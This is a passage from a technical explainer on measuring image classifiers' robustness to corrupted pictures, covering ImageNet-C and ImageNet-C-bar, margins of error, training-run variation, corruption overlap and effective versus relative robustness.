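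| Training | No adaptation | Batches of 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

After adaptation, the ordinary network scores better than unadapted AugMix and ANT, which both needed special training. A table that mixed adapted and unadapted scores would therefore be misleading. Readers couldn't correct for adaptation by subtracting a constant, because the effect varies between models. ANT beats AugMix without adaptation but loses to it with adaptation. A ResNeXt-101 network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures barely improved (51.7 to 51.6), and a larger version got worse (45.7 to 47.3).

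An unadapted score measures how well a fixed network handles corrupted images without adapting to them, while an adapted score measures how well it does after processing other images with the same corruption at the same severity. ImageNet-C makes adaptation easy because it groups images by corruption type and severity. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the 75 conditions together, adaptation lost almost all its benefit, reducing error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

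Adaptation makes sense for a car in a long hailstorm or a hospital scanner with a constant fault, but less sense for a website that receives unrelated photographs. Even for the car, the test scores may be too high. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the pictures so that each batch contains a mixture of classes, but a car's camera delivers its frames in order, and a hundred frames in a row may show the same lorry. Schneider and colleagues also recommend reporting adapted scores alongside the usual ones, which is reasonable if the scores are clearly labelled.

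An evaluator can also adapt a network by accident. In PyTorch, the simplest version of the method is to leave the batch-normalization layers in training mode, so forgetting to switch the network to evaluation mode has much the same effect. A sign of this error is that the network's prediction for an image changes with the other images in the batch.

### The margin of error from photographs

Once the evaluator has settled the preparation and the software, there is still sampling error. For a single condition in which ResNet-50 gets 39% of 50,000 photographs right, the 95% margin is

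$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{50{,}000}} = 0.0043,$$

or about 0.4 percentage points either way. This describes how much the accuracy would vary if someone collected another 50,000 photographs in the same way and applied the same corruption.

ImageNet-C has 3.75 million pictures, and putting that number into the formula gives a margin of only 0.05 points for the average over all conditions. This is too optimistic, because the 75 conditions reuse the same 50,000 photographs. If a photograph shows a small dog half hidden behind a sofa, the network is likely to get it wrong in fog, in snow and under most kinds of blur. Suppose that each condition has the same margin and that the results for any two conditions have correlation $\rho$. The margin for the average is then

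$$0.43\times\sqrt{\frac{1+74\rho}{75}} \text{ points}.$$

It equals 0.05 points if $\rho = 0$, 0.27 points if $\rho = 0.4$ and the full 0.43 points if $\rho = 1$.

Evaluators don't need to estimate $\rho$ if they use the bootstrap, which measures how a score varies when the test set changes. They start with a table that has one row per photograph and one column per condition, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each error. They draw 50,000 rows at random with replacement, so some photographs appear more than once and others not at all. Each row keeps all 75 of its results, because drawing the 3.75 million results separately would lose the correlation between conditions and make the score look more precise than it is. They compute the score from the new table, repeat the process at least 1,000 times, and take the range of the middle 95% of scores. The same procedure works for mCE,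 with AlexNet's published errors held fixed.

What a bootstrap should resample depends on the data. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. Each error it reports is an average over 200 bootstrap resamples of the test set. An error bar would come from the spread of those resamples instead. The models take as input a window of recent measurements that moves forward one step at a time, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole stretches of a recording rather than individual windows.

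### The margin of error from corruption types

A margin of 0.4 points covers only the 15 corruption types in the benchmark. Someone who wants to know how ResNet-50 copes with corruption in general could treat the 15 types as a sample from a larger population. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* lists the network's accuracy on each type. The mean is 39.2% and the standard deviation is 11.45 points, so the 95% margin is

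$$2.145\times\frac{11.45}{\sqrt{15}} = 6.3 \text{ points},$$

where 2.145 is the value from the $t$-distribution for 15 observations. The interval runs from about 33% to 45%. Adding photographs would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of types.

Even this interval depends on the doubtful assumption that the corruption types are a random sample. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose them by hand, and there is no obvious population to sample from. The types also overlap, most obviously the three kinds of noise, so they carry less information than 15 independent types would. Treating the benchmark's four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) as the independent observations would give a margin of about 15 points. The 6-point figure is best read as a warning that a different list of types could give a quite different average.

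Two models' averages can still differ clearly when one falls inside the other's interval. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, scores 45.0% in the same table, just inside the upper end of ResNet-50's interval. But it scores higher on all 15 types, by 3.2 to 9.7 points. Applying the formula to these 15 differences gives an advantage of 5.8 points with a margin of 0.9. The margin is small because types that are hard for one network are also hard for the other.

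Pairing by corruption type helps less when the models have different weaknesses. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks averages 29.1%, about 10 points below the ordinary version, but the margin of error on that difference is 7 points. The margin is wide because the difference varies by corruption type. The attack-resistant model scores 40 points lower than the ordinary one on fog and almost nine points higher on pixelation.

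### Comparing models on the same photographs

Pairing works for photographs as well. If two models take the same test, the photographs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let $b$ be the share that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and its 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose one model gets 39.4% of 50,000 foggy photographs right and another gets 39.0% of the same photographs right. If the first model alone is right on 5.2% of them and the second alone is right on 4.8%, the margin of error on the 0.4-point difference is 0.28 points, so the first model is probably better. An evaluator who treated the results as coming from separate sets of photographs would calculate a margin of 0.6 points and be unable to tell which model is better.

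Both models should get the same corrupted pictures, including the same random noise. For an average over many conditions, the evaluator can bootstrap the difference between the models' average scores by drawing photographs as before and keeping both models' results for each photograph together. This requires each model's answer to every picture, which a published table of accuracies does not include.

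### Why the largest drop is too large

Some evaluators report the worst-case drop, the largest fall in accuracy over all combinations of corruption type and severity. This figure tends to overstate the true worst case because each measured drop is a little too high or too low by chance, and picking the largest favours the ones that are too high.

As an extreme example, suppose that a model's true drop is 20 points in all 75 conditions. With 1,000 photographs, each measured drop might have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 75 would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the truth, so the evaluator would typically report a worst-case drop of 23.6 points. The bias is usually smaller when conditions share photographs or when one condition is much worse than the rest. With 50,000 photographs, the bias in this example would be only half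 a point, so it matters less for ImageNet-C than for benchmarks with small test samples, such as VLM-RobustBench.

A minimum has the opposite bias. Brandt and colleagues report the lowest severity at which any fault, on any one sensor channel, makes a model no better than always predicting the average. Their chemical-plant dataset has 33 channels and ten kinds of fault, so at each severity there are 330 chances for an unlucky measurement to lower the score. One of their air-quality datasets has nine channels, which gives only 90 chances. Part of any difference between the two datasets' scores could therefore come from the number of combinations tested.

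A simple remedy is to split the photographs in half, find the worst condition on one half and measure its drop on the other. The second measurement is free of the selection effect. It may slightly understate the true worst-case drop if another condition is actually worse, but then the two conditions probably have similar drops.

### Variation between training runs

These margins apply to one trained network. Training starts from random weights and shows the pictures in random order, so a second ResNet-50 from the same recipe will have different weights and a different score. Mintun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 five times with each of several methods. With ordinary training, the average error on the ImageNet-C corruptions was 58.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs. With that much variation, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 1.1 points about one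 time in twenty, even if they were tested on more photographs.

AugMix had an average error of 49.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7. Patch Gaussian, Lopes and colleagues' method of adding noise to a square patch of each training image, had an average error of 49.3% with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both methods are clearly better than ordinary training, but these results don't show that either is better than the other. Comparing single runs could easily have put either one ahead by half a point.

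Scores on a single corruption type can vary much more than the average across types. Mintun and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ten new types of corruption. The average error was 27.1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but on one type of noise the standard deviation was 5.1 points.

These differences may not show up in clean accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined models for images, medical scans, language and health records. In every area, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed did equally well on ordinary test data but differently on harder tests. If a developer trains several networks and keeps the one with the best clean accuracy, how well it handles fog may therefore depend on luck.

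The claim determines whether the error bar should include variation between training runs. A carmaker that has already chosen a network needs only the uncertainty for that network. A researcher who says that a training method improves robustness has to train several networks with the method and several without it. That takes a lot of computation, since each ImageNet run by Mintun and colleagues took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. For ANT and DeepAugment, they tested only the networks that the methods' developers had published, so those scores have no error bars for training variation.

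## How the choice of corruptions changes the ranking

Patch Gaussian and AugMix tie on ImageNet-C, but AugMix does better on a different set of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested both on ten new corruption types that are about as hard for an ordinary network as ImageNet-C's original 15. Patch Gaussian's error was 56.6% and AugMix's was 52.4%.

The likely reason is that both methods alter the training pictures, and some alterations resemble the test corruptions more than others. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so this affects many published scores.

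### Training on look-alikes

Training on one corruption may not help with others, even similar ones. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted photographs from 16 everyday classes, such as dog and car. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did little better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Training on every distortion except one type of noise gave 11 to 14% accuracy on that noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it.

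Training on a near copy of a test corruption can raise the score. In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of alteration each and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Geometric alterations, such as shifts, helped a great deal, but colour changes did not help. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a few overlaid copies that have been shifted look like a blur.

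Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) provide a larger example in *PRIME*. Their method applies random filters, warps and colour changes to each training picture and blends the results with the original. They left out added noise because most benchmarks forbid it, but blending in the colour changes still produces grainy pictures that resemble noise. They tested a small ResNet on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. Training with the colour changes alone raised its accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4%. Accuracy rose by about four points on blur and on the digital corruptions, and stayed at about 54% on weather. The average over all 15 types rose by 10.2 points, and almost 80% of that gain came from the three noise types.

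### Minimal sample distance

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues start with a network that has had no special augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They describe a transform $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by how far it shifts these numbers on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

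Two transforms are similar if they cause similar shifts. An augmentation method produces many different transforms, and the minimal sample distance (MSD) uses only the one that comes closest to the corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\| .$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 transforms from the augmentation method, and the average over $c$ covers 100 random versions of the corruption, such as 100 draws of noise.

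Comparing the average augmentation with the average corruption, an alternative to MSD, predicts error poorly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise, probably because networks can learn a lot from rare examples. MSD, like the error, stayed low for most mixtures, while the distance between the averages rose steadily as the noise became rarer.

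For the main test, they took nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour. A training scheme can include or omit each one, which gives $2^9 = 512$ schemes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and measured its error on 15 corruption types. For each type, they compared the schemes' ranking by MSD with their ranking by error. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The same three types had the lowest correlations when a different network supplied the features.

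These correlations are less conclusive than 512 networks might suggest, because the schemes share only nine ingredients. One ingredient, solarizing, adds bright pixels to a picture much as impulse noise does. Half of the schemes include it, so it alone could account for much of the 0.90 correlation.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence because it changes only how similar the training transforms are to the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues sorted 100,000 AugMix transforms by their distance from those corruptions and trained networks on selected parts of the list. Using only the most distant transforms lowered accuracy by around five points, while using only the closest raised it by about one point. Training on 100 of the closest was enough to beat ordinary AugMix. The gain is small because ordinary AugMix already produces some of these close matches, and a network doesn't need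 to train on them often.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains part of a method's score, the score should get worse on corruptions that do not resemble those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new types, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and noises, each at ten strengths that still left the picture recognisable to people. They then drew 100,000 sets of ten types on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this limit, choosing the types furthest from ImageNet-C would have favoured the most extreme distortions. In each set, they measured how far every corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. The ten types that contributed most to these distances became ImageNet-C-bar, which papers write with a bar over the C.

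They fixed this procedure before seeing results for any augmentation method, so they could not have picked types to make a particular method look bad. The final list includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippling light at the bottom of a swimming pool. Few of these are common in real photographs. A score on ImageNet-C-bar indicates whether robustness extends to unfamiliar corruptions, but it is a poor estimate of how often a car's camera software will be right.

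The table gives ResNet-50's average errors after different kinds of training, with the test pictures corrupted in memory. AutoAugment selects alterations that improve clean accuracy, and Stylized-ImageNet adds training pictures repainted in other visual styles.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
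| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method does worse on the new list. Patch Gaussian falls behind AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet, which it had beaten by 5.7 and 3.1 points. It trails AugMix by 4.2 points, much too large a gap to come from chance in training, since the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points or less for both methods. However, the same two methods are in first and second place on both lists.

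Patch Gaussian's small remaining gain comes mostly from one corruption, blue-noise samples, on which its error is 8.3 points lower than with ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues concede that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise and may be on the list because their distance measure failed. On the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian's average error is 56.2%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

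ImageNet-C-bar may be harder for any network better than the ordinary one used to match the two lists. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation.

| Network | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (small) | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
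| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Three do better on the new list, one does equally well, and one does slightly worse, although its web pictures may already have contained some of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The new list is therefore not harder in general. However, the Noisy Student result is less reassuring than it looks. Its training includes some augmentation, and it beats the plain EfficientNet-B0 by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, the same pattern as in the first table.

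Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) later found larger reversals on smaller pictures. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, they compared AugMix with a combination of Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of training pictures. On TinyImageNet, AugMix is more accurate on the original 15 corruption types (36.1% against 30.3%) but less accurate on the C-bar types (34.0% against 38.2%). Each figure is the best of three runs, so small differences are unreliable, but picking the best run probably doesn't explain a change from a six-point lead to a four-point deficit.

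In the same study, Random Erasing, which blanks out parts of the training pictures, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 1.3 points on the original corruption types but by 7.9 points on the C-bar types. A developer who had tested only the original types would probably have dismissed the method.

### How much of the gain carries over

All seven augmentation methods in the first table still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, so their benefits aren't limited to one benchmark. AugMix keeps 60% of its gain, DeepAugment 58%, ANT 41% and Patch Gaussian 13%. The figures for DeepAugment and ANT are rough because their developers used different training settings. Mintun and colleagues think broad methods transfer better because one of their many alterations is likely to resemble a new corruption.

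*PixMix* (2021), which mixes training pictures with fractals and other intricate patterns, is a stronger case for transfer. Its mCE on ImageNet-C is 65.8, compared with 78.2 for ordinary training, or about 10 percentage points less error. On ImageNet-C-bar, its error is 44.3% instead of 61.0%, almost 17 points lower. But three of the ten corruption types account for 60% of that gain, with errors falling from between 77% and 86% to about 48%. ImageNet-C-bar contains several artificial patterns, and PixMix's fractals may happen to resemble them. If so, its success would be another example of training on look-alikes of the test corruptions.

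Modas and colleagues see resemblance to the test corruptions as a sign of success, because they think augmentation should cover as many of the possible distortions as it can. For both PRIME and AugMix, they made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs and measured how close the nearest version came to each ImageNet-C corruption of the same photograph. PRIME's average distance was less than half of AugMix's, which they suggest may explain its higher accuracy on ImageNet-C (55.0% against 48.3%). They take PRIME's closeness to ImageNet-C to show that it covers many of the possible distortions.

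That is reasonable if the method's breadth is what makes it close to ImageNet-C. But a narrow method can also be close to several corruptions on the list, as Patch Gaussian is to the noises. A developer therefore needs a second, dissimilar list of corruptions to tell a broad method from a narrow one.

Some of the benefit of augmentation may not come from its resemblance to the test. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tested augmentation methods against corruptions, deliberate attacks and pictures from unfamiliar sources. Every method improved overall robustness except StyleAug, the only one that never produced pictures close to the originals.

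### The overlap score

The corruptions in a benchmark can also resemble one another, as ImageNet-C's three noises do. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* calculates the overlap between two corruptions from three copies of the same network. One trains on clean pictures only, the second also trains on corruption $c_1$, and the third also trains on $c_2$. If $R^{m}_{c}$ is the retention of network $m$ on corruption $c$ (corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy), the overlap is

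$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose the standard network has a retention of 0.50 on blur. Training on blur raises it to 0.90, and training on noise raises it to 0.60. Noise training gives a quarter of the benefit of blur training, so the first fraction is 0.25. If the same calculation for retention on noise, with the two kinds of training swapped, gives 0.20, the overlap between blur and noise is the average of the two fractions, 0.225. A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself.

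Two corruptions can have an overlap of 0 even when training on one improves robustness to the other. If training on noise gives half of the benefit on blur, but training on blur makes the network worse on noise by the same proportion, the fractions cancel and the score is 0.

The researchers calculated the overlap for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions with two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and got very similar results. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation contribute most to the overlaps. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers a partial explanation. Noise mainly affects fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast change a picture over broad areas. Training with Gaussian noise makes a network less sensitive to changes in fine detail, which improves its results on all the noises and many blurs but worsens them on fog and contrast.

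The eight related types make up more than half of ImageNet-C. The table gives the average corruption error (CE, the error relative to AlexNet's) on these eight types and on the other seven. It also gives the CE for two corruptions outside the benchmark, one that covers the edges of the picture with a plain border and one that covers part of the picture with a plain square.

| ResNet-50 training | Eight related types | Other seven types | Border | Square |
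|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment gains 22 points on the eight related types and 10 on the rest. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* attributes such differences to the benchmark's imbalance, because developers of robust networks used ImageNet-C to judge their progress. The imbalance probably contributes, but the ordinary network also had more room for improvement on the eight types, and damage to fine detail may be easier to train against.

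The results for the border and the square are more worrying, because DeepAugment makes 13 to 14% more errors on them than the ordinary network does. Its CE is 60 on the border and 72 on the square, compared with 53 and 63 for the ordinary network. ANT and Stylized-ImageNet are also worse than ordinary training on both, although AugMix is not. These two corruptions are not typical, because the researchers picked them for not overlapping with anything in ImageNet-C. But a camera with something stuck to its lens could plausibly produce similar images, and the results show that a method can do much better on the benchmark and still do worse on other corruptions.

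### Holding corruption types back

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruption types, like other machine learning data, into a development set and a final test set. The four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for development would not be enough, because they are too similar to the 15 in the test.

This can work, as ImageNet-C-bar showed by revealing that Patch Gaussian's gains were narrow. But ten types of corruption are still a small sample. Without blue-noise samples and checkerboards, the errors would be 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, so two of the seven methods would appear to barely reduce error. AugMix would still be ahead, at 54.3%. The list is also public, and a developer who uses it to choose between versions of a method has turned it into development data. Publishing the error on each type at least lets readers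 see whether a gain depends on only one or two types.

### Adding only types that do not overlap

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* suggests adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. This would exclude a fourth kind of noise. But applying the rule strictly from the start would leave few corruptions to test, and the same researchers' follow-up work counts against such a strict rule.

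In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) calculated the overlaps among 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories. Five are roughly spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth is mixed. To check the categories, they measured the accuracy drops of 21 varied networks on every corruption. Across these networks, the drops on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. The overlap score therefore identifies corruptions whose accuracy drops tend to vary together.

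They then drew thousands of lists from these categories and measured how well networks' accuracy drops on each list correlated with their drops on naturally shifted pictures. The average correlation was 0.716 with one corruption from each category, 0.740 with two and 0.748 with three, so overlapping types still added some information. Balance also mattered, as lists of 12 corruptions that covered all six categories very unevenly had a correlation of only 0.680. These differences are modest, and on one of the five natural test sets, ImageNet-V2, the original ImageNet-C did better than the balanced lists.

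### Weighting by group

Keeping the 15 types and averaging the results within each group, then across groups, is simpler but makes the imbalance slightly worse with ImageNet-C's official groups. Noise has three types and the other groups have four each, so its weight rises from 20% to 25%. The gain from PRIME's colour changes, which help mainly with noise, would grow from 10.2 points to 12.1.

The result depends on how the corruptions are grouped. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports errors on each official group for an ordinary network and for one trained on images that a second network, a U-Net, had altered to make them difficult. The last three rows of the table each weight those errors differently.

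| | Ordinary network | Network trained on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 76.0% | 85.3% |
| Blur | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Weather | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Digital | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Average with 15 equal types | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Average with four equal groups | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Average with noise and blur as one group | 62.9% | 62.2% |

The ordinary network has the lower error whether each corruption type or each of the four official groups gets equal weight. If noise and blur are combined into one group, as their overlap would justify, the other network has the lower error. This weighting is no less reasonable than the other two.

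Weighting groups equally, like weighting types equally, assumes that each one matters equally to the user. It also assumes that the list includes every important group. The border and the square have zero weight in all three averages, so no regrouping of the 15 types would reveal DeepAugment's losses on them.

### Replacing the average

The way a benchmark combines its results can also affect how much a few parts influence the ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how many parts of a language model benchmark a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top. It assumed that such training gives a perfect score on those parts and changes nothing else. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the typical model would need 16 subjects if the ranking used average scores and 44.5 if it used the mean win rate.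 A model's win rate on a subject is the share of models it equals or beats, and the mean win rate averages this over all subjects. A large gain on one subject can make up for many small losses in an average score, but it has a limited effect on the mean win rate.

The same reasoning applies to a method that gains 40 points on noise and little elsewhere. Reaching the top would probably take fewer corruption types than the language-model figures suggest, because training on one kind of noise also helps with the others. A win rate has drawbacks too. It can change whenever someone adds another model to the comparison, and a carmaker can't use it to work out how many pictures the network will get wrong.

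## Separating robustness from clean accuracy in the ImageNet testbed

A network can do well on any set of corruptions without being especially robust, because it may simply make fewer mistakes on all images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tried to separate robustness from overall accuracy by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

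Taori and colleagues start from two hypothetical models. When the test data changes, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is the one to deploy, because it is more accurate both before and after the change. But the paper calls the first more robust, because it loses five points while the second loses 14. Clean accuracy is a confounder, since it raises accuracy on the changed data whether or not a model is robust. The second model's lead shrank from ten points to one. To judge whether that is a poor result, we need to know how accurate an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy would be on the changed data.

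### Effective robustness

The testbed includes 78 standard models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any method meant to improve robustness. Taori and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on the changed data against its accuracy on the original test set and fit a straight line to the points. Before fitting, they convert every accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the scale. For example, the steps from 80% to 90% and from 90% to 95% both halve the errors, and they are almost equally long on the logit scale.

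If the fitted line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$, an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$ should have an accuracy on the changed data of

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big).$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its observed accuracy minus this prediction,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original data and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the changed data.

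An invented line with slope 1 and intercept −0.7 predicts 66.5% for the first model and 81.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +8.5 and −5.7 points, respectively. The first model has higher effective robustness under any line that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% clean accuracy.

The line fits very closely on some real test sets. One is ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Every standard model does worse on it, but the line accounts for practically all of the differences in accuracy between models ($r^2 = 1.00$).

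Taori and colleagues also list each model's average accuracy on corrupted pictures, so anyone can fit a line for corruptions. Their average covers 20 kinds of corruption and counts 18 of them twice, once from the stored files and once in memory, so it differs a little from an ImageNet-C score. Take eight ordinary networks from the list: AlexNet, VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and the ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The best-fitting line is

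$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{corrupted accuracy}) = 1.18\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 1.64.$$

A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has a clean accuracy of 77.5%, which is a logit of 1.24. For that value, the line predicts a logit of −0.18 on corrupted pictures, or 45.6% accuracy. The network's actual accuracy on them is 50.8%, so its effective robustness is +5.2 percentage points.

### Relative robustness

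A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. If it lowers clean accuracy a great deal and corrupted accuracy somewhat less, the model ends up above the line but gets more pictures wrong than before. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ without the method:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

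Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, shows why effective and relative robustness are both needed. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test that uses video frames, a network fails on a frame if it misclassifies that frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbours. Adversarially trained models average +6.7 points of effective robustness on this test, because they cope better with small changes between frames than their accuracy on single frames would suggest. The adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50 average +4.3 points. But the relative robustness of these variants averages −8.5 points, so on average they get more of the video frames wrong than an ordinary ResNet-50.

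This happens because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 82% to 94% for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in its main test, compared with 99.4% for the best ordinary models.

A network can also have positive relative robustness without effective robustness. Training it on more data of the same kind moves it up along the line, so it gets more corrupted pictures right, but no more than its clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both numbers to be positive.

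Relative robustness depends on two training runs, so variation in either one affects it. *Suppress and Diversify* gives results for eight runs of its method on ResNet-18. These runs score 1.3 to 4.7 points above an ordinary network's 32.9% on ImageNet-C, while their clean accuracy is 0.7 to 1.0 points lower. The gain in every run supports the method. But the comparison has only one ordinary network, and the best run gained more than three times as much as the worst, so describing the variance as minimal understates it.

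The table applies both measures to corruptions, using the eight-network line and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the starting point.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Retention | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | 34.5 | 0.55 | −1.7 | – |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.4% | 30.0 | 0.52 | +6.2 | −9.2 |
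| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 26.8 | 0.65 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 17.5 | 0.77 | +15.5 | +16.7 |

Adversarial training looks slightly better than AugMix on effective robustness, but AugMix is 18 points better on relative robustness. The adversarially trained network ranks ahead of the ordinary one on accuracy drop but behind it on retention. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix comes first on every measure of robustness.

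### What counts as unchanged robustness

These measures disagree because each uses a different rule for how corrupted accuracy should change when a network's clean accuracy rises but its robustness does not. The table illustrates this with ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which classifies 56.5% of clean and 21.6% of corrupted images correctly in this testbed. It shows the corrupted accuracy each rule predicts for a network that has ResNet-50's clean accuracy but is no more robust than AlexNet or, in the last row, than ordinary networks in general.

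| Measure | Rule for unchanged robustness | Predicted corrupted accuracy | ResNet-50's result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | The same number of points lost | 41.2% | 0.4 points better |
| Retention | The same share of clean accuracy kept | 29.0% | 12.6 points better |
| Effective robustness | On the line for ordinary networks | 43.3% | 1.7 points worse |

Relative mCE follows the first rule, so it shows almost no change in robustness between the two networks. Relative corruption error is still in use. For example, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it and lets the evaluator choose the reference model.

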